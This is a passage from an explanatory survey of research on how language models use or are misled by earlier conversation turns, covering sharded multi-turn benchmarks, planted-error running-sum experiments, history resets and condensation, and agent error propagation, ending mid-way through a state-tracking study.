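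A model's score can depend as much on what the developer's software keeps between steps as on the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent must discover by playing. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, notes that the adapter also condenses longer conversations, so the 37-point gain combines the effects of two changes to the history. These scores are for one model, so they don't show whether Astra uses preserved reasoning better than an earlier model would.

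### Better use of history or greater general ability

A model can fail a MultiChallenge item for reasons unrelated to its use of earlier turns. In the dessert conversation, one model might not use the earlier mention of the allergy, while another might use it but suggest marzipan because it fails to identify almonds as an ingredient. Both fail, so a newer model that identifies ingredients more accurately would score higher without using the conversation any better.

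There is good evidence that a model's general ability strongly affects its scores on these tasks. Mai and Attia ranked recent models on five long-context tasks, including MRCR, and compared the ranking with one for general capabilities. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order.

GPT-5.2 fits this pattern. It made a large gain over GPT-5.1 on MRCR, but it also improved on two tests that don't depend on an earlier conversation. Scores rose from 17.6% to 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and from 64.2% to 86.3% on a test of locating items in screenshots. On Scale's board, the Thinking version of GPT-5.1 scores 63.41% and the Instant version scores 51.23%. Reasoning before answering may help a model review the conversation, but it also helps with problems that have no earlier turns.

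From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions in one message, rose from 81.0% to 87.4%. The score on MultiChallenge, with the original grader, rose from 27.8% to 38.3%. The MultiChallenge gain is larger in points, but the failure rate fell by 34% on IFEval and only 15% on MultiChallenge. By that measure, GPT-4.1 improved more at following instructions in general than at following them across turns.

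Finding a particular reply in a long chat seems to be partly a separate skill from general ability, and one that developers can train. In OpenAI's results from April 2025, the reasoning model o1 scored 74.3% on a mathematics competition and GPT-4o scored 13.1%, but on MRCR, which tests this skill, o1 scored 22.1% and GPT-4o scored 31.9%. GPT-4.1 beat both on MRCR, although o1 was well ahead of it in mathematics. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 to pick out information from past messages and to attend to text across its whole context window. General reasoning seems to count for more on MultiChallenge, where o1 scored 44.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 38.3%.

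To isolate the use of history, researchers would have to test an older and a newer model on the same requests, with and without the earlier turns. If F is a model's score with the full history and N its score without it, the change in the benefit of history is

(F_new − N_new) − (F_old − N_old).

Suppose an older model scores 60 with the history and 20 without it, and a newer one scores 80 and 45. The newer model scores 20 points higher with the history, but the history raises its score by only 35 points, compared with 40 for the older model. On MRCR, the score without the history is close to zero because no model can reproduce a poem it hasn't received. Testing without the history therefore adds little there, and a better control is to give the model the same information in a single message, as Lin and colleagues did.

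No published study appears to compare the scores of successive generations of chat models on tasks that depend on earlier turns. The closest is *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026), which tested four models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4. It measured how similar each model's replies with the chat history were to its replies without it, but not whether the replies were correct. The median similarity was about 0.40 to 0.45 for all four models, so the history changed the replies of old and new models to a similar degree.

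*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) measured the quality of five models' answers to questions about images. Two were successive versions of the same model, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, but the main results are averages over all five. On one measure, giving the models their earlier dialogue raised the rate of invented details by 11.7 percentage points. The models tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims instead of describing new parts of the image.

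Other experiments provide parts of the missing comparison. Şenol and Huang and colleagues removed earlier replies for several models, but the models were not successive generations. Li and colleagues blanked out replies for five models. A 2026 rerun of the experiment by Laban and colleagues tested newer models on tasks spread over several turns.

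## Tasks revealed over several turns in the Lost in Conversation experiments

Laban and colleagues compared tasks given whole with tasks given in pieces. They split up questions from existing benchmarks and had a simulated user reveal the pieces over several turns. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, and other researchers have used its method to test newer models and possible remedies.

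### One task in three forms

The experiment covers six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools ("actions"), solving school arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Laban and colleagues prepared about 100 instructions for each kind, generally in four steps:

1. A language model divides the instruction into segments that each contain one piece of information. The researchers drop instructions with fewer than three segments.
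2. The model rewrites the segments as short conversational messages, called shards. The first shard gives the overall goal, and the others have to make sense in any order.
3. The researchers run the task ten times with the original instruction, ten times with all the shards in one message, and ten times with those shards shuffled. They discard the task if either shard version scores less than 80% of the original.
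4. They review and edit the remaining shards by hand.

The table gives one of their arithmetic problems in the three main conditions, in slightly altered wording.

| Condition | What the user sends |
|---|---|
| Full | One message: Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every quarter of an hour. How long will he need to get 60 for a fight with his sister? |
| Concatenated | One message that lists five points and asks the model to use them all: How long until Jay is ready for the fight? His opponent is his sister. He makes 20 snowballs an hour. He wants 60. Every 15 minutes, 2 melt. |
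| Sharded | The same five points in five separate messages, with a reply from the model after each |

The answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, leaving Jay a net gain of 12. A model that has received every point except the last may reasonably reply "three hours". After receiving the last point, about the melting, it has to abandon that answer, which is still in its conversation history.

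Rewriting the instruction as shards might have lost a detail or made the task harder to understand, which could also lower scores in the sharded condition. The concatenated condition controls for this by giving the model all the rewritten shards in a single turn. Models' scores in this condition were 95.1% of their scores with the full instruction, so rewording explains little of the drop in the sharded condition.

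This control doesn't show which part of the conversation causes the problem, because in the sharded condition the information arrives in stages, the model's own replies come between the pieces, and no message tells the model to combine them. Other researchers have since removed the replies from sharded arithmetic conversations to test the effect of the replies separately.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given all the shards and the conversation so far, chooses the shard that fits best, and rephrases it. Its prompt describes the user as "inherently lazy" and allows it to reveal at most one shard per turn. If the model under test asks about something the shards don't cover, the simulated user replies with something like "I don't know". The model under test is not warned that the information will come gradually.

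Whenever a reply contains an answer, the software extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out, and the best answer counts. A model can therefore make several attempts in the sharded condition, but only one in the other two. The extra attempts should raise its score, so they cannot explain the drop.

### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

Each model attempted each instruction ten times per condition. For scores S₁ to S_N, each between 0 and 100, Laban and colleagues calculate three measures:

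- average score: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N;
- aptitude: A = percentile₉₀(S);
- unreliability: U = percentile₉₀(S) − percentile₁₀(S).

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on its best attempts, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst attempts. Suppose a model's ten scores on one instruction are 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 70, 90, 90 and 90. Its average is 60, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 90 − 20 = 70. A model that scored 60 every time would have the same average, but an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0.

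These measures give odd results on the four tasks where a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0. With ten attempts, any number of right answers from two to eight gives an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A drop from ten right answers to six therefore counts entirely as a loss of reliability, while a drop from eight to two changes neither measure, even though the average score falls by 60 points.

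### Results for the first 15 models

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table shows the average scores of two of the strongest models.

| Task | GPT-4.1: full | Concatenated | Sharded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
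| Actions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

All 15 models did worse in the sharded condition than in the full one. Performance fell by 39% on average, with aptitude falling by about 16% and unreliability rising by 112%. GPT-4.1's aptitude, for example, fell from 82 to 71, and its unreliability rose from 14 to 47. The exact split between aptitude and unreliability depends on how percentiles behave on tasks scored as right or wrong. But many of the failed tasks were within the models' abilities, because the same model often completed the same sharded task on another attempt.

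The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, didn't help much either. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 with full instructions but about 30 in sharded conversations, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Small differences in an early reply can still occur at that setting and lead the rest of the conversation in different directions.

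The drop can occur with only two turns. In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues merged the shards of 31 long instructions into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one piece to 49 with two. It kept rising, to 71 with eight pieces, although the researchers concluded that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability did not rise steadily after three pieces.

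Spreading a task over several turns does not always lower scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored no lower when they translated a German document two sentences at a time than when they received it whole. Each new message in that task adds sentences but leaves the earlier translation valid, whereas a new message in the snowball problem can make the previous answer wrong.

### Why the models may get lost

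One recorded conversation shows how early guesses can interfere with later answers. The simulated user asks Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and estimates their calories. The user then explains that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and later gives the calories for each. The model correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but gives 45,000 as its final answer instead of the total, 85,000.

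Laban and colleagues propose four causes for failures on tasks revealed over several turns: models answer too early, rely too much on their earlier wrong answers, make too little use of the middle of the conversation, and write long replies full of assumptions.

The Lost in Conversation analysis of early answers grouped the Python and arithmetic conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score was 30.9 when that attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the last group than in the first.

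This correlation does not prove that early answers caused the lower performance, because the models determined when to answer. Some problems may be harder to solve and also make an early guess more likely. The groups also combine two tasks, Python and arithmetic, so a difference between the tasks could be mistaken for an effect of timing.

The scoring rule may contribute as well, because a conversation stops as soon as an answer is right. If a model first answers on the third of five planned turns, a correct answer comes at the end of the conversation, while a wrong one comes 60% of the way through if the conversation runs all five turns. Unless the researchers measured timing against the planned number of turns, correct first answers would always count as late. A stronger test would randomly assign the turn on which a model may first answer.

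Laban and colleagues came closest to such a test when they told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score over four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. This is weak evidence against the role of early answers, because they don't report how much the hint delayed those answers.

The analysis of reply length is better controlled. It compares attempts by the same model at the same instruction, so differences in difficulty between instructions cannot explain the result. Conversations with the shortest replies had an average score of 40.7, and those with the longest averaged 35.6. On the actions task, however, conversations with the shortest replies had the lowest scores. It is also uncertain whether longer replies lower scores, since a model that is already confused may write more.

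Longer answers also suggest that models build on their earlier attempts instead of starting afresh. Even correct Python solutions were 27% longer in sharded conversations than when models received the full instructions at once. The evidence that models neglect middle turns comes from the summaries, which cite their source documents. In summaries written on the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third.

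### Newer models and a mediator that rewrites requests

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* described a rerun by Laban and his team on newer models. The headline presents 33% as a maximum, but the article gives it as the new figure for the average drop, which was originally 39%, so some individual drops were presumably larger. Python tasks improved the most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. The conference version of the paper still covers only the original 15 models.

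The newer models may have improved by about three percentage points instead of six, because the 33% and 39% drops may use different baselines. The original 39% drop is relative to full instructions, but The Decoder describes the 33% as comparing sharded with concatenated tasks. The original drop was about 36% relative to concatenated tasks.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models and GPT-4o-mini on the four right-or-wrong tasks. They put the shards in a logical order so that, for example, a user would not change a variable before defining it. They also tested a remedy they call a mediator. The table shows averages over the four tasks, with five runs per instruction.

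| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its full-condition score in the sharded condition, more than the much older GPT-4o-mini, which lost 38%. The GPT-5.2 loss is calculated from a full-condition average of 91.1, the mean of its four task scores, although Liu and colleagues print 92.7. On Python, GPT-5.2 lost 53% and DeepSeek's model lost 20%. The smaller Python losses in the rerun therefore don't extend to every newer model in every test.

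The mediator is a second language model between the user and the assistant. It reads the transcript and writes one complete request, which the assistant then answers. Another model produces the mediator's instructions by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks and extracting general rules. Under one rule, the mediator should collect facts only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies. The gain of 20 to 24 points therefore combines the effects of removing the replies, gathering the information into one message and applying the learned rules.

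Liu and colleagues argue that models fail because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack ability. In their account, when a message leaves out information, the model fills the gap with what a typical user would want. They argue that larger models would make the same kind of guess, so scale alone cannot solve the problem. They also defend early answers as a reasonable response to users who expect immediate help.

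Their argument fits the early turns, when information is missing, but it is less convincing at the end of a sharded conversation, when the model has all the pieces. The original models did nearly as well with those pieces in a single message as with the full instruction, so the wording was clear enough for them to work out what the user wanted. It is still unclear why they combined the same pieces less successfully after a conversation.

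### Repetition, resets and condensation

Laban and colleagues tested two simple ways of repeating what the user had already said. In the "snowball" condition, every user message repeats all the earlier shards. In the "recap" condition, the conversation runs as usual, but a final message tells the model that its answers were wrong, repeats all the shards and asks it to try again. These are the averages over the four right-or-wrong tasks.

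| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

A recap is hard to use in practice, because software cannot identify the user's last message in advance. But its result is the paper's best evidence that the earlier conversation itself makes answers worse. After the recap, GPT-4o had all the information in one message, as in the concatenated condition, and had already made several attempts. It still failed on 23.4% of tasks, compared with 9.1% when the same information came with no earlier conversation. The result doesn't show whether the extra failures were caused by the model's wrong answers, the scattered user messages or the statement that the model had been wrong.

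Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new chat when a conversation goes badly. The user can first ask the model to consolidate all the requirements so far, then paste the result into the new chat. They base this advice mainly on the high scores in the concatenated condition, but a model's consolidation could be less accurate than the researchers' own list of shards.

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the restart. Their system monitors how uncertain the model is about each token it writes, using the entropy

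H = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where P(v) is the probability the model gives to token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as it spreads the probability over more tokens. If the average entropy of a reply exceeds that of the previous reply by more than a set threshold, the model rewrites the user's messages so far as a single prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers it, and the conversation continues from there without the old replies.

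With these resets, GPT-4o averaged 75.6 over five tasks, compared with 51.4 in ordinary sharded conversations and 79.2 with concatenated instructions. The resets may not account for most of the 24-point gain over ordinary sharded conversations. Khalid and colleagues report one reset per 51 shards for GPT-4o and about six shards per task, or one reset for every eight or nine tasks. Even if every reset turned a failure into a success, the score would rise by only about 12 points. Unless a few tasks with very rare resets distort the reported average, something else must have raised the scores. A difference in the simulations is a likely cause, because Khalid and colleagues took the ordinary sharded scores from Laban and colleagues instead of running that condition again.

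Their comparison of different reset rules on Llama 3.1 8B is more informative. On actions, resets triggered by entropy raised the score by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random ones. The entropy rule triggered the fewest resets, which suggests that timing matters. On database queries, the entropy rule also raised the score more than fixed intervals did (40.0 points compared with 26.1), but it used more than twice as many resets.

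Condensing the history is less drastic than restarting the conversation. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compress four turns at a time into a single, shorter user message and reply. The compression runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait. The method uses a simple rule to skip compression when the history appears too dense to compress safely. On sharded arithmetic, it cut the average history from 1,260 tokens to 354, and Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 83.45% to 84.80%.

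Singh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance across their ten datasets (p = 0.118). On database queries, the score rose by 2.5 points although the history shrank by only one token, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Their results are good evidence that software can shorten many histories without much loss in performance, but weak evidence that shortening them restores performance lost over a conversation.

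Ordinary summaries of the conversation did worse than the method of Singh and colleagues, often because they left out the user's instructions. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary summaries raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 54.7.

### Simulated and real users

Unlike many people, the simulated user reveals one small fact at a time and seldom objects to a wrong assumption. Liu and colleagues argue that this passivity lets the model drift further from the user's goal. A real user who asked about cinnamon rolls and received calories for a chocolate croissant would probably point out the mistake. People also don't always give information piece by piece. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang, Anderson and Hofman in which people entered complete tasks into a chat interface in their own way, and gave the whole instruction 34% of the time.

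Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary use, but they think real conversations may be harder for models. The simulated user states the goal at the start, never revises the request and eventually supplies everything the model needs. Real users may misunderstand a term, give up in frustration or want something impossible.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models to imitate human users because chat models trained to be helpful assistants did this poorly. GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when these more realistic simulated users replaced chat models playing the user. But they are still simulations, and the comparison doesn't show how much people would help by noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

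## Running totals with planted errors in the history

A model may fail in a sharded conversation because of its own wrong replies, the gradual arrival of information, or the conversation's growing length. Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of wrong replies in a running-sum experiment by varying only the share of mistakes in conversations of the same length.

### The task and its scoring

The first message contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Every later message names one or more of these words. The model has to look up their values, add them to a running total that starts at zero, and reply with the new total and nothing else. Three turns with one word each, using values from the paper's sample dictionary, look like this:

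| Turn | Word | Value | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | could | 25 | 82 |

The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, which leaves only the ability Sinha and colleagues call execution. When they tested the parts of the task separately, models made almost no errors looking up values or adding two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when models kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and it was clearly worse when they also had to look the numbers up.

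The planted-error test uses turn accuracy, so a mistake carried over from an earlier turn doesn't count again. If the history wrongly gives the total as 12 instead of 15 and the next value is 7, a reply of 19 counts as correct and 22 counts as wrong, even though 22 is the true total and the prompt asks for the sum of all turns.

Some of the recorded errors are failures to follow the required format. For instance, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote a calculation such as "39 + 51 = 90" where only the total was allowed.

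### The horizon formula

Sinha and colleagues also use a second measure, task accuracy, which is the share of runs that contain no mistake up to a given step. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of completing H steps without a mistake is then p multiplied by itself H times. Setting that equal to a chosen success rate s gives

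pᴴ = s, so H · ln(p) = ln(s), and H = ln(s) / ln(p).

H is the horizon length. At s = 0.5, a model with p = 0.99 has a horizon of −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, the horizon is about 693 steps. The two models differ by only 0.9 percentage points in single-step accuracy, but the second can work for ten times as many steps. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress can look small on short tasks even when it is large on long ones.

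The formula assumes that turn accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment it declined as the conversations went on. Qwen3-32B, with thinking turned off, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99%, it would not have fallen to half until turn 69. Falling to half by turn 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. The decline could mean that length makes each step harder, that earlier mistakes cause new ones, or both.

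Only the effect of length can shorten the horizon, because the horizon ends at the first mistake and the history contains no errors before then. If one error makes later errors more likely, the steps are not independent, but this affects only the steps after the first mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports this dependence in models' written reasoning, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. A model with those rates would have a horizon of about 22 steps, calculated from the 3.1% alone, but the 8.9% would matter in a long conversation that continued after a mistake.

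### Accuracy at turn 100

Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by giving the models artificial histories in the usual answer format and measuring turn accuracy at a fixed late turn, mainly turn 100. With an error-free history, any drop in accuracy comes from length alone, and any further drop as the share of errors rises is self-conditioning.

The experimenters found that both length and earlier errors reduced accuracy. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, but the loss was smaller in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, non-thinking models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), were nearly perfect. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the experimenters added errors to the history. Greater size largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but did not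 prevent self-conditioning.

According to one figure caption in the paper, scale increases self-conditioning. The main text's conclusion, that scale does not reduce it, is the safer reading. A model that scores close to 100% on a clean history can fall further than one that has already declined, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a stronger tendency to repeat mistakes. The experimenters could do only 20 to 50 runs for the largest models. A score of 90% from 20 runs has a standard error of about seven points, so small differences between those models mean little.

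Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. The opening message includes correct worked examples for the model to imitate. A history full of wrong totals also looks like a set of examples, so the most likely continuation may be another wrong total.

The test is good evidence that wrong answers in the history cause new errors, because the experimenters chose the error rate. But the running sum is unusually repetitive, which may make a pattern of mistakes easy to continue. Şenol used more varied events, and other researchers have planted wrong answers in ordinary problems.

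### Why thinking helped

With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Even when asked to reason step by step, Gemma3 models stopped writing out their reasoning if the history contained only answers, so Sinha and colleagues had to include reasoning in the earlier turns. They generated faulty reasoning with a program, because changing only the answers would have left wrong totals that contradicted the correct reasoning above them. The models' accuracy still fell as the error rate in the history rose.

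Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the stability of the thinking models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, may have made them less likely to continue patterns in the text. Alternatively, removing earlier reasoning from the history may help, because the model then works on each turn more independently.

Neither leaving reasoning out of the history nor reinforcement learning seems enough on its own to protect a model from earlier errors. The non-thinking models' histories also contained answers without reasoning, and those models still made more mistakes as errors accumulated. Qwen3 models have the same training whether thinking is on or off, but they were protected only with it on. Writing out new reasoning at the current turn therefore seems necessary. The faulty reasoning in Gemma3's history may explain why step-by-step prompting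 failed, but Gemma3 and Qwen3 were also trained differently. A better test would put faulty reasoning back into a thinking model's history and leave everything else unchanged.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested part of the second explanation on tasks that require several turns of tool use. They compared keeping the reasoning from earlier turns with deleting it, and left the earlier actions and results in place in both cases. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

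| Model | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 |

Deleting old reasoning made little difference to the Qwen3 models, so missing reasoning is less likely to explain their resistance to planted errors. This evidence is indirect because the deleted reasoning was the models' own and contained no planted errors. Deletion severely hurt Baichuan-M2-32B, so developers can't assume that removing old reasoning is harmless.

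Reasoning can matter even more within a single long job. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the thinking model gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5 hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from a text, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. When the model kept its reasoning, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a hash were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, although some of those were development runs cut short. Without the reasoning, the success rate fell sharply. Moving the same text from the model's reasoning channel into its visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls.

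These calls all belong to one continuous task, whereas each turn of the running sum needs only the last total and the new value. The result therefore doesn't contradict the stability of the Qwen3 models, but it is evidence against a general rule that models do better without their old reasoning. None of these later experiments repeats the turn-100 test on a newer thinking model, so the evidence that thinking prevents self-conditioning still comes from Qwen3.

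### Avoiding new slips without repairing old ones

The thinking models' stable turn accuracy means they kept adding the latest value correctly, not that they noticed or corrected a wrong total. A user who wanted the sum of all the values would still get the wrong answer.

Sinha and colleagues report that the thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to answers from earlier turns. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the models' high scores. To score well, a model had to continue from the last total, because adding up all the values again would give the true total, which would be marked wrong. Perhaps the models used the last total but did not examine the earlier ones.

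In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested whether a planted error persists. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a series of records and numbered each reply. At about step 100, Serval raised the number in one of the model's replies by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. The model still added one correctly at each step, so turn accuracy would not have revealed the error.

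In another 20 runs, every message after the planted error began with a reminder of the correct count. All 20 runs returned to the correct count, after a median of one step. A single reminder was less reliable in a harder version, where irrelevant text before each message disrupted the count. The count went wrong in 15 runs, and Serval gave one reminder after the first error in each. Eight of these runs then stayed correct for at least five steps, but four of the eight later went wrong again. The experiment shows that the model can use a correct count when given one. It doesn't show that the model can produce one itself, because the reminders came from a program that knew the true count.

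Adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total. Without interference, Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. This difference in difficulty may explain why one planted error in the count persisted without causing further errors, whereas histories containing many errors made models less accurate on the running sum.

Recovery is also uncommon when the mistakes are a model's own. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps on two collections of multi-turn tool tasks. The model corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the errors and recoveries, so the exact figures depend on its judgement.

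### Shorter histories and self-checks

Sinha and colleagues tried two remedies, the simpler of which was a sliding window that keeps only the most recent turns. Gemma3 12B performed better as the window shrank. This fits the self-conditioning explanation, because a shorter window contains fewer past mistakes. But it also contains less text, and the tests didn't separate the two effects.

A sliding window works on this task because the last total sums up everything before it. It would fail if a later message depended on something outside the window, such as the nut allergy in the MultiChallenge conversation. If the last total in the window is wrong, the model can't correct it, because the earlier words it would need are outside the window.

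The other remedy was to tell the model to check its previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This check is a long calculation that gets longer with every turn. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy later fell more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often overthought the check and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

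### Long sums in a single message

The paper's best-known numbers come from a different test, in which the model receives all the words in one message. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not complete more than six steps.

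If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, its result would require an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. The test doesn't measure how a model uses conversation history, because it contains no earlier replies and no planted errors. A model could do very well on it and still continue from a wrong total in a conversation.

### Mistakes made by agents

Agents take actions, so their mistakes can alter files, databases or web pages. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning, in which an agent repeats or builds on its earlier mistakes, in failed runs from three benchmarks: ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text; GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Using other researchers' notes on why each run had failed, they estimated that self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on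 WebShop and 20% on GAIA.

These estimates are much weaker evidence than the planted-error test. They cover only failed runs, and no one replayed a run with its mistakes removed. An agent might repeat a useless search because its earlier searches are in the history, or because it doesn't know a better one.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) is a larger study in which people labelled every step of 2,620 runs by models including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. A step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. The study has the same limitation as the smaller one. Self-conditioning may explain some of the increase, but hard tasks also produce clusters of errors, and a deleted file can make the next action fail whatever the history contains. Software agents often recovered because their tools reported errors, while agents operating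 a computer often stayed stuck even though they noticed their mistakes.

In the running-sum task, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the text also corrects the total. But an agent's conversation history can differ from the state of the outside world. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied this in a benchmark where agents fill in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong entry. They then changed the history but not the grid, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score is the share of correct entries among the next two or three that still needed work.

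| History given to the new model | Correct entries (%) |
|---|---|
| Original record of the error | 50.1 |
| Original record plus a neutral note | 50.6 |
| Original record plus a note identifying the error and giving the right value | 65.8 |
| Record falsely changed to show that the agent had saved the right value | 43.7 |

The false record contained the right value and no visible mistake, yet it produced the worst results, probably because it presented the entry as finished while the grid still held the wrong value. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss came from other entries. Most of the truthful note's benefit came from the entry it named, where the model had been given the answer. The note also came from the user and said that work remained, so its truth was not the only difference from the false record. The models were also continuing another model's work, so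 this is not strictly a test of self-conditioning.

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues had agents use simulated everyday apps. They varied whether a change to a database had taken place and whether the history reported that it had succeeded or failed. When the change had not taken place, models completed 45% of tasks with a truthful report of failure and 28% with a false report of success. When it had taken place, they completed 49% with a truthful report of success and 38% with a false report of failure. Software that removes errors from an agent's history therefore also needs to check whether the effects of those errors remain.

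## State tracking over 100 turns with a transcript or a verified summary

The running-sum task repeats one small operation, and the experimenters chose which errors to put in its histories. Şenol instead let models work from their own replies. The first of two studies compares the full history with the user's turns alone in short conversations. The second compares the full transcript with an always-correct summary over 100 turns.

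### Short problems with and without the model's replies

Study 1 used 48 arithmetic problems that Laban and colleagues had split into four to nine pieces each. Three models replied after every piece, in one run with the full history and in another with only the user's messages. Each reply had to end with a number or a statement that the model needed more information. The table shows how many problems each model answered correctly after the last piece.

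| Model | Right with full history | Right with user-only history | Right only with user-only history | Right only with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 (0.688) | 43 (0.896) | 12 | 2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 (0.854) | 46 (0.958) | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 (0.063) | 17 (0.354) | 16 | 2 |

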